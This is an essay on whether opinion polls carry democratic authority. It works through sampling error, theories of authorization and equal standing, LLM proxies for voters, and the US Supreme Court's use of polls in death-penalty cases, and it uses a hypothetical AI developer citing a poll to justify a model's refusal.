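# Whether Opinion Polls Carry Democratic Authority

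## What a poll measures and what democratic authority is

In an opinion poll, researchers question a sample of people to estimate what a larger population thinks. Newspapers, governments and companies have cited the results since the 1930s, often as though a majority of respondents had settled the matter. Democratic authority seems to be a different kind of thing. A decision has it when the democratic way it was made gives people a moral reason to comply. Pollsters and their critics have long disputed whether a poll can carry any of that authority. The dispute now also matters to companies that build AI systems, since some cite public opinion to justify how their models behave.

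Suppose a polling firm conducts an honest, competent survey of 1,000 adults, and 62% of them say that an AI model should refuse a certain request. The model's developer makes it refuse, reports the figure correctly, and announces that the public has decided. The question is what the developer is claiming, beyond the figure itself, by saying "decided."

### From 1,000 answers to an estimate

A poll's accuracy depends a good deal on how the firm found its 1,000 people. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so a statistician can calculate how far such samples tend to differ from the population. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) compares the sample to a spoonful of soup, which is enough to judge the taste of the whole kettle if the cook has stirred it thoroughly. Random selection, like stirring,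 makes a small portion likely to resemble the whole.

Let p be the share of the population that would answer "refuse". If the firm drew many random samples of n people, the share answering "refuse" would scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. The firm does not know p, so by convention it assumes p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or 0.0158. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0158 = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The firm can therefore put the population's share between 59% and 65%.

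The size of the population has almost no effect on the margin of error, provided the population is much larger than the sample. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the firm would need 4,000 interviews to halve it. When Gallup, the polling company, asked Americans in September 2005 whether a random sample of 1,000 adults accurately reflects the nation's views, 68% said no, although a majority also thought the nation would be better off if leaders paid more attention to polls. The doubters were wrong about the arithmetic, since a result of 62% is more than seven standard errors above one half and chance in sampling is not a plausible explanation for the majority.

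The margin of error, however, covers only chance differences in who is sampled. It doesn't account for the many people who decline to take part. Bowman (2001), in *Knowing the Public Mind*, reports two American studies from the 1990s in which 58% of the people interviewers reached by telephone refused or broke off the interview. Pollsters adjust for this by weighting the answers they have. Griessl (2023), in *From Skopein to Scraping*, describes this as, in effect, estimating the opinions of the missing people from those of demographically similar people who did respond.

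Question wording and order also affect poll results, and no sampling method removes that effect. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* describes a Cold War experiment in which interviewers asked half a sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 36% agreed. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters. Ninety percent said it should, and 73% of them then said the United States should let communist reporters work there. Each figure is a valid estimate, within its margin of error, of how the population would have answered the question in that position.

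The 62% is an estimate of the share of the population that would have given this answer to this question, as the interviewers asked it that week. Those answers may not be settled opinions. In July 2001, when a Gallup poll on federal funding of embryonic stem-cell research let people say that they "didn't know enough to say", 57% did so, according to Bowman. The estimate also doesn't predict what the same people would think after studying and debating the matter, which is why some theorists claim more authority for a sample that deliberates first. It will probably never be checked against the whole population. Days after the pollsters wrongly called the 1948 American presidential election for Thomas Dewey, The Spectator (1948) pointed out that only elections let anyone compare a poll with what the whole population does. On any other subject, the comparison would require a referendum.

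### Information, reasons and decisions

Even if the estimate is accurate, the developer still has to choose whether to treat it as information, as a reason to weigh, or as a binding decision. People who disagree with the majority would have to accept very different things in each case.

Used as information, the figure shows the developer roughly how many people the refusal will please and how many it will annoy, and it may correct a guess that the developer's staff had formed by talking mostly to one another. Pollsters usually defend their work as a source of such information. Newport, Shapiro and colleagues (2013), in *Polling and Democracy*, a task force report for the American pollsters' professional association, observe that a vote picks a representative and expresses hardly anything else, so anyone who wants to know what voters meant has to look elsewhere. Gallup's *Six Reasons Polling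 Is Valuable in a Representative Democracy* adds that polls reach the millions who do not vote and put a check on politicians who claim to know what "the American people" want. Wilson Quarterly's *Poll Power* makes a similar point about leaders who mistake a narrow election victory for a mandate. Polls can be useful in all these ways without anyone owing the majority anything.

A developer who treats the figure as a reason goes further, and counts the fact that most people want the refusal in its favor. Other facts count against it, such as how much the minority loses or what specialists know about the danger of the request. Newport and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they write that citizens' opinions should influence decisions without having "ultimate or exclusive power", and that polling data provide no "blueprint for action". Their members disagreed about how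 much weight those opinions should get, but agreed that someone other than the people polled should decide.

Saying that the public *has decided* means that the weighing is over, and it is the only one of the three uses that needs democratic authority. A binding decision gives the 38% a reason to go along with it even if they are right that it is a mistake. If a strong argument for answering the request turned up a month after the poll, a developer who had treated the 62% as one reason among several would weigh the reasons again, but one who believed that the public had decided would have to keep the refusal in place until the public decided otherwise.

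### Authority and legitimacy

In *Rule Over None* (2014), the political philosopher Niko Kolodny separates three questions that people treat as one when they ask what justifies democracy. The question of institutions is why anyone should want to establish or keep democratic ones. The question of authority is why a decision's being made democratically gives someone who opposed it a moral reason to comply. The question of legitimacy is why its being made democratically makes it permissible to impose the decision on that person, by force if necessary.

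The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* notes that a person can consistently prefer democracy to every alternative and deny that anyone has a duty to obey its decisions, so showing that democracy is best need not show that it has authority. Philosophers use "legitimate authority" to mean several things: that a state is justified in coercing its members, that its directives create duties, or that it has a right to rule which its citizens owe it to respect. In what follows, legitimacy means that it is permissible to make a decision and impose it on those it binds, and authority means the power to give them a moral reason to comply.

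For the developer, the institutional question is whether it is good for AI companies to run polls. Perhaps it is, for the reasons the pollsters give, but that leaves the harder questions open. The developer has built a refusal into a product, and it will affect people who want to make the request whether or not they agree with it. The question of legitimacy is whether the poll makes this permissible, supposing it would not have been otherwise. The question of authority is whether the fact that 62% of a sample favored the refusal gives a user who disagrees a moral reason to accept it instead of looking for a way around it, or gives an engineer who thinks it a mistake a moral reason to build it. A company may have other grounds for refusing. The request might be dangerous or illegal, or the company might not want to sell that service, but those grounds would be just as good if nobody had run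 a poll.

### Procedures and results

Philosophers give two main kinds of explanation for democratic authority. On procedural views, it comes from how people make a decision, and on instrumental views, it comes from the quality of the results.

Peter Singer offers a typical procedural argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. People who share a society need common rules but disagree about what they should be. Anyone who insists on getting their own way is in effect claiming to be dictator over the rest, and these claims cannot all succeed. Giving each person an equal say is a compromise in which everyone gives up the same thing. The outvoted then have a reason to comply even if the majority is wrong, because defying the result would mean claiming more than an equal say. Other procedural views start from self-government, or from the idea that laws must be justifiable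 to each citizen through free debate among equals. All these views base authority on what people did and how they related to one another while doing it.

Richard Arneson holds that political power is power some people exercise over others, and that only the protection it gives to the interests or rights of those subject to it can justify it. So any distribution of power, including an equal one, can be justified only by its results. Instrumentalists who favor democracy point to its record, as Amartya Sen does when he observes that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a fairly free press.

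On this second kind of view, a poll might do quite well. In his jury theorem, the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely than not to identify the better of two options, votes sincerely, and judges independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The theorem applies equally to poll respondents who meet these conditions. If 1,000 such respondents each have a 55% chance of being right, the chance that most of them are right is about 99.9%. Respondents interviewed separately may even judge more independently than voters do at the end of a campaign.

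The theorem's conclusion depends entirely on its assumptions. If each of 1,000 people has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 73% of the time, and if each has a 45% chance, the majority is almost certainly wrong. Respondents who have never thought about a subject may have no better than an even chance. The theorem also assumes that people judge independently, but respondents read the same news and hear the same questionnaire. A shift from 36% to 73% caused by one preceding question is the kind of shared influence that this assumption rules out. Even if the theorem did hold, the minority would have a powerful reason to change their minds as well as their conduct, which seems more deference than a democracy should ask of an opposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about voting, and it applies equally to polls.

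The case against treating a poll as a binding decision therefore depends largely on procedural views. A pure instrumentalist has no objection in principle. If following the 62% led to better decisions than the developer's other options would, the poll could count for a great deal. But the instrumentalist needs evidence of better decisions, which a margin of error does not provide. The instrumentalist must also be ready to drop the poll as soon as a panel of experts does better, because on this view the method has no authority of its own. Some philosophers combine procedural and instrumental requirements. David Estlund holds that democratic procedures have authority because they do better than chance and are the best at reaching good decisions among the arrangements that all reasonable citizens could accept. On his view, even a poll with an excellent record would have authority only if all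 reasonable citizens could accept its use.

### What the first pollsters claimed

The founders of polling did not separate these views. Their chance came in 1936, when the *Literary Digest*, which had correctly predicted five presidential elections from huge mail-in polls, predicted that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt. George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley polled a small fraction as many people, and all predicted Roosevelt's victory. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo 2006) shows that from then on they sold their method as a science and a service to democracy, while earning most of their income from market research for corporations.

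Crossley wrote in 1937 that scientific polling would let the whole nation work with its legislators on the laws within two or three days and at moderate expense, and he called it "the long-sought key to 'Government by the people'". Roper called polls "democracy's auxiliary ballot box". Both he and Gallup thought polls were in one respect more democratic than elections, because interviewers also reached people who never voted. Sidney Verba later made a fuller defense of surveys, based on their equal treatment of citizens. Gallup, who wrote *The Pulse of Democracy* with Saul Rae in 1940, called the poll a "sampling referendum". He liked to quote James Bryce, the British observer of American politics, who had looked forward to a time when the will of the majority could be known at every moment. According to Splichal's *Political Institutionalisation of Public Opinion Through Polling*, Gallup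 even presented poll results as a "mandate from the people" to the government.

These claims went further than Gallup's method could support. His interviewers in those years filled quotas by age, sex and economic status and chose the individuals themselves, so his samples were not probability samples. Griessl notes that Gallup switched to random selection only after his 1948 election forecast failed.

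The word "mandate" also met resistance at the time. A 1938 article, *Quantitative Methods in Politics*, distinguished measuring opinion from holding elections, and considered a census of opinions less "democratic" because it lacks an election's voluntary side. The American Historical Association pamphlet quotes a writer's mocking remark that if referendum results were all that mattered, a roomful of $25-a-week clerks could run the government by adding them up. The pamphlet itself takes the milder position that polls can show Congress what people know, how strongly they feel and where they divide, and that Congress should then use its judgment.

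Gallup was closer to that position than his slogans suggest. He offered polls as a remedy for defects in representation, above all pressure groups that passed themselves off as the majority. Legislators would use polls to learn more accurately what their constituents wanted. He did not propose that poll results take effect as law or that legislatures give up their vote, so the developer who says that the public has decided is claiming more for 1,000 interviews than Gallup did. He and Rae also warned, as Bowman recalls, that the young industry would need to be evaluated again later.

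Gallup promised correspondence, a match between what a government does and what people want, however the match comes about. On procedural views, democratic authority requires more than a match, including at least authorization, equal standing, public reasoning and accountability. People authorize a decision when they knowingly confer the right to make it or make it themselves. They have equal standing when none of them ranks above another in making a common decision. Public reasoning is the open exchange of reasons among the people a decision will bind. Decision makers are accountable when they must answer to others who can contest, sanction or remove them. A general election, with a campaign before it and another election to follow, provides some of all four. A poll might provide one without the others, so each needs its own test. Authorization comes first because the developer claimed that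 the public had *decided*.

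## Whether survey answers authorize a decision

Anyone who thinks the developer's poll did decide something can appeal to a respectable theory of democracy. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1971 that the defining feature of a democracy is a government that keeps responding to its citizens' preferences and counts them as political equals. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes this as a widely shared view and gives an example of a government violating it. Spain's government backed the American invasion of Iraq although a large majority of Spaniards opposed it. Spaniards had not voted on the invasion, so people who call the decision undemocratic are relying largely on opinion polls, and most of them would not think this weakens their complaint.

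If democracy requires only responsiveness, the pollsters' complaints about how little an election reveals become an argument for using polls instead. A pollster can ask about one issue at a time and ask again next month. On this view, if 62% of the public want the refusal and the developer supplies it, the result is democratic, and whether anyone also *authorized* the refusal seems a formality.

### Getting what one wants and having a say

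Kolodny distinguishes correspondence from influence, which the responsiveness view conflates. A decision corresponds to a person's choice or judgment if the two match. She has influence over the decision if her choice or judgment helps bring it about. An outvoted citizen has influence even though the decision goes against her choice. If a ruler happens to share a person's opinions, his decisions correspond to her judgment, but she has no influence over them.

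If a benevolent ruler commissioned excellent polls and always did what the majority wanted, policy would match majority opinion almost perfectly. Yet nearly everyone would contribute nothing to any decision, because the pollsters would never call them. The few they did call would have some influence, perhaps without knowing it, but only for as long as the ruler chose to listen.

In *Defining Democratic Decision Making*, Arrhenius tests a definition by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö. On that definition, a method is democratic if the majority's will causes the result and a different majority will would have caused a different result. A "lucky dictator", who agrees with the people by coincidence, fails the test. In a similar case from Estlund, dictators have already decided to ban bicycles from the roads when somebody, out of curiosity, takes a vote or a poll and finds a majority for the ban.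 The majority got its way, but nothing it did caused the ban.

The benevolent dictator is a harder case because she passes Tännsjö's test. She bans bicycles because the majority wants them banned, and she would have allowed them if the majority had wanted that. Arrhenius still denies that her method is democratic, since she decides whether to follow the popular will and could change her mind at any point. He therefore proposes a stricter test, which requires a method to produce the majority's choice in every possible voting situation where the majority expresses a will. Under a method that passes, the dictator's wishes affect the outcome only through her vote, if she has one.

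The developer's poll would probably fail even Tännsjö's test. If 62% of respondents had wanted the model to answer a request that the company's staff thought dangerous, the staff would presumably have refused it anyway, and nobody would have announced that the public had decided. If the company irrevocably bound itself to follow the poll whatever the result, it would be giving up real power, which would satisfy the part of Arrhenius's stricter test that concerns the ruler. It would still be an open question whether the respondents were doing the kind of thing that voters do.

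### What a voter does and what a respondent does

Before a vote, a body with the power to do so fixes the options, the electorate, the date and the counting method, and makes them public. The counting method can change who wins. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven voters and three candidates. Four voters rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If the candidate with the most first places wins, a wins with four. If each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, b beats a by 9 points to 8. Both counts read the ballots correctly, so the winner depends on which rule was in force when people voted.

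A pollster has the same methods available but can pick one after seeing the answers, or publish both counts without choosing between them. Sometimes no count will help. In Ingham's example, three groups of citizens disagree about a war. The first would prefer to escalate it, then to end it, then to continue the present policy. The second would prefer to end it, then continue, then escalate. The third would prefer to continue, then escalate, then end it. If any two of these groups make up a majority, then whatever the government does, some majority would have preferred something else. A government that has promised to respond to majority preferences cannot keep its promise here, however good its polls. Citizens voting under a fixed procedure will still produce a decision. Ingham concludes that such paradoxes are a much bigger problem for theories that give ordinary citizens a small role than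 for direct democracy, where citizens determine policy themselves.

Once the rules are in place, a voter acts by marking a ballot that she knows officials will count toward a result, and she may mark it for any reason she likes. If she votes for her second choice because her first cannot win, she has said nothing false, because nobody asked her which she preferred. A survey respondent who named her second choice when asked for her first would be giving a false answer and would make the estimate slightly less accurate. If researchers showed the morning after a referendum that many voters had misunderstood the proposal, the result would normally stand, whereas a pollster who found that many respondents had misunderstood a questionnaire ought to withdraw the figure.

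Interviewers rarely tell respondents how their answers will be used. A respondent can believe that an AI model should refuse a certain request and also believe that a legislature or the company's own specialists should make that decision. Her answer doesn't commit her to a view on who should decide. In a binding ballot, however, voting for the refusal would mean taking part in the decision.

Estlund compares a voter to a member of a firing squad, who shoots intending to bring about the execution if it comes down to that one shot, and who takes part in it even if the other bullets would have been enough. On this comparison, a voter takes part in the decision even though one ballot almost never changes the result in an electorate of millions. A person whom no pollster called has not taken part, even though the voter appears to have hardly more influence than she does.

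The tally then settles the matter, even when the numbers are close. A result of 50.4% carries a referendum, but in a poll of 1,000 people it is well inside the margin of error, and a careful pollster will report that opinion is evenly divided. Voting rules can even resolve an exact tie by drawing lots, which would make no sense as a way to find out what the public thinks. Arrhenius recalls that members of the Swedish parliament settled several votes this way between 1973 and 1976, when its two blocs held 175 seats each.

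Parliament did not make the result of the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union legally binding. But the government had sent households a leaflet promising to implement whatever voters decided. Voters therefore had good reason to think they were making the decision, and many politicians who had campaigned on the losing side accepted that they had made it. If a developer made a similar promise to its 1,000 respondents and kept it, they would in effect be voting, whatever the company called the exercise. The rest of the public would still have authorized nothing, unless it had agreed that these 1,000 people could act for it.

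Not voting also differs from not answering a poll. Someone who stays home on election day leaves the decision to those who turn out, though she may disagree with them or be staying home in protest. Where the rules require a minimum turnout, her absence may even help defeat the proposal. Either way, she chose not to use her vote, and officials accept that choice.

Pollsters treat a refusal as missing data. If a woman declines to answer because she does not want a company to cite her opinion, the firm may still estimate it by giving more weight to the answers of people like her. An election official who did this for nonvoters would be committing fraud, but the pollster is doing nothing wrong, since a poll aims to describe the whole population, including people reluctant to answer. However, because the poll estimates the opinions of people who declined to give them, its results can't show what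 those people agreed to.

### Whether a vote reports a preference

A defender of polls can reply that all this is ceremony, and that a vote is still a formal way of stating a preference. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) debated what Rousseau meant by voting. Estlund began by describing "something of a received view", on which votes express preferences and a good procedure combines them to please as many people as fairness allows. If this view is right, ballots and questionnaires measure the same thing, and there is no reason to favor ballots just because they are older.

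Estlund (1990), in *Democracy without preference*, rejects the received view. His doctoral dissertation, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), considers six meanings of "preference" and argues that none fits the concept of a democratic vote. One difficulty arises if Ana's vote means "I prefer the refusal" and Ben's means "I prefer an answer." Both statements can be true because they describe different people, so Ana and Ben have nothing to disagree about yet.

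Estlund proposed that democratic theory should treat a vote as a statement about the common interest. Ana's vote then means that the refusal would be better for everyone, Ben's vote contradicts it, and a majority answers a question they share. Estlund claimed that a theory needs some interpretation of voting before it can praise or criticize democracy, and that this one works where the preference readings fail. He was not describing what voters actually think, and he left open whether people ought to vote this way, or to vote at all. In the 1989 exchange, he inferred that members of a faction who vote on what would be good for the faction are answering a different question from everyone else, so adding their votes to the others does not pool the voters' wisdom.

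A pollster could accept all of this. Pollsters can ask people what would be best for everyone, and the answer "an AI model should refuse this request" already sounds more like a judgment about that than a report of taste. A pollster who words the question carefully may even know better than an election official what question people were answering. So the content of a vote does not distinguish it from a survey answer. If anything in Estlund's work distinguishes them, it is his later argument that governments should do as people say and not merely as they want.

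He imagines a government that reads citizens' attitudes with electrodes, without anyone voting, and then does whatever the majority wants. He argues that the people's views would control this government without the people themselves controlling it. He compares this to a man telling a friend never to invite him to dinner just because he would like an invitation. The friend then invites him for exactly that reason. Even if the friend judged the man's wishes perfectly, the friend ignored what he said.

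In politics, somebody would have to judge what the people want. Estlund objects to government by experts because being right about what is just doesn't give a person authority over anyone, and he thinks the same holds for experts on what the people want. The objection is weaker against a probability sample than against electrodes, since anyone can check the arithmetic of sampling. Still, whoever chooses the order of the questions can change the result substantially, as the Cold War experiment with communist reporters showed. Officials can word a ballot question badly too, but campaigners can contest the wording before anyone votes.

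Even a real vote needs a reason why its result should bind the losers. In a 1962 essay, the philosopher Richard Wollheim pictured democracy as a machine. Citizens feed in their choices at fixed intervals, and the machine combines them into a single choice, which society acts on until the next round. Wollheim asked, in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *By the People*, why someone who has put in one choice and got back another should "feel any obligation to accept it". As Hansson (2010) recounts in *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox*, Wollheim's voter picks policy A because he thinks A ought to be enacted. As a democrat, he also thinks society ought to enact whatever the machine puts out. When it puts out B, he seems to believe both that A ought to be enacted and that B ought to be enacted instead.

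Wollheim himself argued that the two beliefs are compatible because they rest on different kinds of principles, one about the merits of policies and the other about whatever a certain procedure selects. Estlund's dissertation sets out what it calls the Correction Solution, in which a voter who has made a statement about the common interest can take the majority's contrary statement as a correction. He recognized that the minority might then simply be deferring to the majority, and gave a chapter to the problem.

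Neither solution helps the developer much. Wollheim's voter faces a difficulty only because he accepts the machine and entered his choice on that understanding. A survey respondent among the 38% has accepted no such machine, so when he hears that the company has adopted the majority's answer, he contradicts no commitment by continuing to think that the model should answer the request. The majority might persuade him that he was wrong if he had grounds to think the sample reliable on such questions, but he would then be yielding to evidence, as he might yield to a good article on the subject.

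### A register in place of an election

Stating a preference may differ less from casting a vote than this suggests. *Democracy without voting* (Munn 2019) proposes abolishing voting while keeping democracy. It responds to epistocrats such as Jason Brennan, who would restrict the vote to people who know enough to use it well, and to lottocrats, who would select legislators, voters or the deciding ballot at random. Munn thinks both groups blame democracy itself for faults that are much worse in the United States than in many other democracies.

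Under the proposal, citizens would name a party when they enrolled as electors. They could change it at any time until shortly before the count, when changes would stop to give officials time to tally. On a date fixed in advance, as election dates are now, officials would count the preferences on the register and share out the seats in parliament in proportion. The party or coalition with a majority would govern. New Zealand or Germany, which already have proportional representation, could adopt the scheme with minor changes, while the United States would have to rebuild its institutions.

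This keeps much of ordinary democracy. The majority still rules, nobody has to reveal a preference, and each person's preference counts once. Munn also expects higher participation, because enrolling and voting would be a single step and people could no longer drop out between the two. Parties could see how their support changed as they announced a policy or replaced a leader, and could plan beyond the next election. Munn also considers filling some seats by lot from each party's registered supporters, but doubts the gain would be worth the trouble.

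One worry is that people might pick a party at enrollment and never reconsider, so parties would compete fiercely to be the first choice. Munn replies that many voters already stick with one party, and that parties with a constant incentive to win people over would give them more reasons to reconsider. Another worry is that a national register of party preferences would squeeze out independents and local groups. To address this, Munn would let electors register a separate local preference.

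*Democracy Without Voting* describes an election with the ballot box left open, though it may sound like government by opinion poll. Every elector can make an entry in the register, and nothing is estimated. Each elector knows what her entry will do, on what date and under what rule. For most of the cycle, the register works as a running poll that shows parties how they stand without requiring them to act. On the day of the count, the same entries choose a government, and a rule that everyone knew beforehand makes them a decision rather than just information.

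Inertia is a more serious problem for authorization than Munn allows. An elector who enrolled at 18 and has not looked at the register since would, at 50, be helping to choose a government by doing nothing. Munn is right that many people vote out of habit, but they still turn out and vote each time. Officials could ask electors to confirm their entries each cycle, though that would bring back the step at which people drop out.

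### Systems that predict a choice

Munn's electors make their own entries, but some researchers have explored having software predict what people would choose. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) review experiments with large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. One project used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, with the aim of letting the models stand in for those people in collective decisions. Another, called Generative Social Choice, used GPT-4 to draft new statements and predict how each participant would rate them. In that project, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Revel and Pénigaud cite simulations that were built from interviews lasting several hours and modeled the interviewees'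 behavior with 85% accuracy.

Lazar and Manuali take the case for such proxies seriously. Politicians often represent their voters poorly. A model trained on one citizen might follow her views more faithfully, and millions of such models could provide some of the virtues of participatory democracy without taking more of citizens' time. Setting aside doubts about accuracy, they call the experiment worth running.

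They nevertheless oppose its official use. Authorization is one of six democratic values they apply, and they trace it to a decision procedure to which every citizen has a right to contribute equally. A society of proxies would still need a rule for combining the proxies' judgments, and Lazar and Manuali doubt that the losing side could reasonably be expected to accept the result. Citizens would also lose the civic virtue that comes from taking part. And a model trained on one survey treats a person's opinions as fixed, when she might have changed them after meeting people who disagree. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them in the informal public sphere to help people find information and understand one another.

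Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac briefly interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country. Their first objection to such a system concerns consent. Everyone can see how ballots turn into a result, and knows that everyone else can too. A model turns a person's words into weights by a process that hardly anyone can interpret, and they argue that people can't commit themselves to something they don't understand. They add that authorization is ordinarily conditional, because people who confer power can withhold it, but few would feel qualified to overrule a system with a reputation for superintelligence. They find a government that claims to match the people's will more worrying than one that visibly fails to, partly for this reason and partly because opponents have nothing left to contest if the claim succeeds.

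A correct prediction of what someone would choose isn't her choice. This objection applies to both models and ordinary polls, whereas the objection from opacity never had much force against polls and may weaken against models if researchers get better at explaining what they do. A man who knows for certain how his wife will vote still may not fill in her ballot, so raising a model's accuracy from 85% to 100% would not remove the objection. But she could appoint a proxy herself, check what it proposed to do, and dismiss it when she liked. That would be an act of authorization much like an entry in Munn's register, and critics would have to object on other grounds, such as the loss of argument among citizens.

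Lazar and Manuali concede that equality and authorization matter much more when the coercive power of the state is at stake than when the question is how a chatbot should converse. So the developer may never have needed the public's authorization for its refusal, but in that case it gains nothing by announcing that the public has decided.

### Polls as evidence in death penalty cases

In death penalty cases, American judges have had to decide how much weight to give polls relative to enacted laws. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and the Supreme Court interprets it according to society's evolving standards of decency. The justices look for a national consensus to determine whether society has turned against a punishment.

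In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), Johnny Paul Penry argued that Americans had come to reject executing people with intellectual disabilities. Penry had such a disability, and a Texas jury had sentenced him to death for murder. Only two states with the death penalty, Georgia and Maryland, had banned such executions, and 14 other states had no death penalty. Penry's lawyers also cited polls. In Texas, 86% of respondents supported the death penalty, but 73% opposed it for people with intellectual disabilities. Polls in Florida and Georgia found 71% and 66% opposed.

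Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, did not dispute the figures. She wrote that the sentiment behind them "may ultimately find expression in legislation", which the Court could rely on as an objective indicator of contemporary values. Until it did, she found too little evidence of a consensus. In *Stanford v. Kentucky*, decided the same day, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for four justices that a consensus must appear in "operative acts" that the people have approved, and declined to rest constitutional law on polls.

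Thirteen years later, 18 of the 38 states with the death penalty had exempted people with intellectual disabilities. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), six justices found a consensus against executing them and held the practice unconstitutional. Justice John Paul Stevens based the ruling on the new statutes, on how consistently the states had moved in one direction, and on the Court's own judgment about culpability. In a footnote he added that polls showed widespread agreement, even among supporters of the death penalty. He listed the polls with the views of professional bodies, religious groups and other countries, and called all these factors "by no means dispositive".

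Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent even to the footnote. He thought only the work of legislatures and the decisions of sentencing juries should count, because the Constitution gives legislatures the role of responding to the people's moral values. He also criticized the 27 polls before the Court because none came with a description of the population surveyed or the sampling method. Most of the questions were categorical, so they could not show whether respondents would accept the penalty in rare cases. He wanted the sponsors of such surveys to present them at trial and face cross-examination.

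Better polling would resolve the complaints about sampling and wording, but not the argument about legislatures. That argument is odd if the justices only wanted to know what Americans thought, because a sound poll is more direct evidence of opinion than a statute, which may result from a lobby, a bargain or a majority that no longer exists. Rehnquist's preference for statutes makes more sense if a consensus has to be something that people have done through their institutions. Stevens was looking for evidence of what people believed, so he had no reason to exclude the polls, yet even he gave them only a supporting role.

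A statute authorizes a decision only in the place that enacted it. Georgia's law bound Georgia, and Virginia's voters had no part in making it. Outside that place a statute is only evidence, as a poll is everywhere. In *Atkins*, the Court used the laws of 18 states as evidence about a national standard, much as it used the polls, and imposed that standard on the other 20 in the name of the Constitution.

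In the poll that Penry's lawyers cited, 73% of Texas respondents opposed these executions. The Texas legislature passed a bill against them in 2001, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it, and they remained lawful there until the Supreme Court ruled the following year.

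## Whether a random sample treats people as equals

Even if the Texans who answered that poll decided nothing, the pollsters may have treated the people of Texas more equally than the state's politicians did. A governor hears mostly from donors, lobbyists and people who write persuasive letters. A pollster who draws a random sample gives a night cleaner who has never voted the same chance of being heard as any of them. Random selection looks like a good way to give people equal standing.

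### Verba's case for surveys

The political scientist Sidney Verba made the best egalitarian case for polls in his 1995 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, published as *The Citizen as Respondent* (Verba 1996). He starts from the idea that officials in a democracy should give equal consideration to every citizen's needs and preferences, and asks whether they could, rather than whether they do. Officials cannot respond to people they never hear from, so they need roughly equal information about everybody. They get much of their information from citizens who vote, write letters, protest, give money and work in campaigns.

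Most of these activities take money, time or skill, which are very unequally distributed. In a study by Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, about 90% of people with advanced education and professional jobs said they planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with around 5% of workers with a high school education in lower-status jobs. Verba's own audience had just benefited from this kind of advantage. When a congressman tried to end National Science Foundation funding for the social sciences, political scientists and their colleagues campaigned to save it, and a member of the congressman's staff remarked on how well they wrote letters.

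Verba thinks officials can fairly pay less attention to people who stay quiet because they want nothing from the government or would rather do something else. But if people stay quiet because they lack the means to speak up, officials who listen only to the active fail to consider everyone equally. Surveys help because answering questions takes almost no resources and because interviewers seek people out. A good survey team calls repeatedly and dials random numbers to reach people with unlisted numbers.

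Two of Verba's examples distinguish people who choose to stay silent from those who lack the means to speak up. In the study's survey, twice as many respondents took the most pro-choice position on abortion as took the most pro-life one. The strongest pro-choice respondents were also three times as likely to have a college education, and they were politically active on many issues. But only 11% of their activity concerned abortion, compared with 58% of the pro-life respondents' activity. Officials who listened to activists would therefore give the pro-life side more attention than its numbers warranted. Verba finds this acceptable because he thinks strongly held preferences should count for more. He thinks polls should only moderate an intense minority's advantage, by letting officials know that the activists are not typical.

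Verba's other example compares recipients of Social Security, the public pension, with recipients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then a cash welfare program for poor families. People on AFDC were more than twice as likely to report serious trouble paying for basic health, housing and food needs in the previous year. Yet three times as many Social Security recipients had been politically active about their program, and they were eight times as likely to belong to an organization concerned with it. He says the AFDC recipients cared just as much, but had less education and fewer civic skills. Survey researchers could find them and ask about their needs, which they knew better than anyone else.

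Verba calls the sample survey "rigorously egalitarian" but says he is "certainly not recommending a government by survey". One of his reasons is that the people who run surveys choose the questions, and someone has to pay them. He adds that people often have no opinion until an interviewer asks for one, and their answers may then repeat what officials and the media have told them. Closed questions also capture little of what people think, and a method that gives everyone the same weight, however much they know or care, is bound to produce a faint and unclear message. Verba recommends surveys as a correction to ordinary politics. He observes that leaders who follow public opinion would do so without polls too, but the opinions they followed would come more often from wealthier neighborhoods.

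A particular problem with the developer's poll is that it doesn't record how strongly people feel. Most of the 62% who want the refusal may care very little, while some of the 38% need an answer for their work. A ballot doesn't record strength of feeling either, but a voter who cares a great deal can also campaign, donate and argue with her neighbors. Pollsters can ask people how strongly they feel, but a respondent can say "very strongly" without giving anything up.

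Equal consideration, as Verba describes it, is something that decision makers owe to people. An official could study the needs of AFDC recipients carefully, give them no less weight than anyone else's, and still make the decision alone. Equal standing requires that people share in the decision on equal terms. The case for a random sample as a way to do that depends on people's chances of being selected.

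### One chance in 260,000

Suppose that a country with 260 million adults, roughly the number in the United States, replaces a referendum with a perfect random sample of 1,000. Each adult has a 1 in 260,000 chance of being selected, and each person selected supplies 1/1,000 of the tally. Each adult's expected share of the tally is therefore 1/260,000,000, the same as if everyone voted, so before the draw nobody can complain that the method favors someone else.

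After the draw, 1,000 people each have 260,000 times the share they would have had in the referendum, and the other 259,999,000 have none. These differences would not even out over time, as they do when people take turns. Even if the country held a new poll every day, an adult would wait 712 years on average for a call, and would have about an 8% chance of getting one in 60 years of adulthood.

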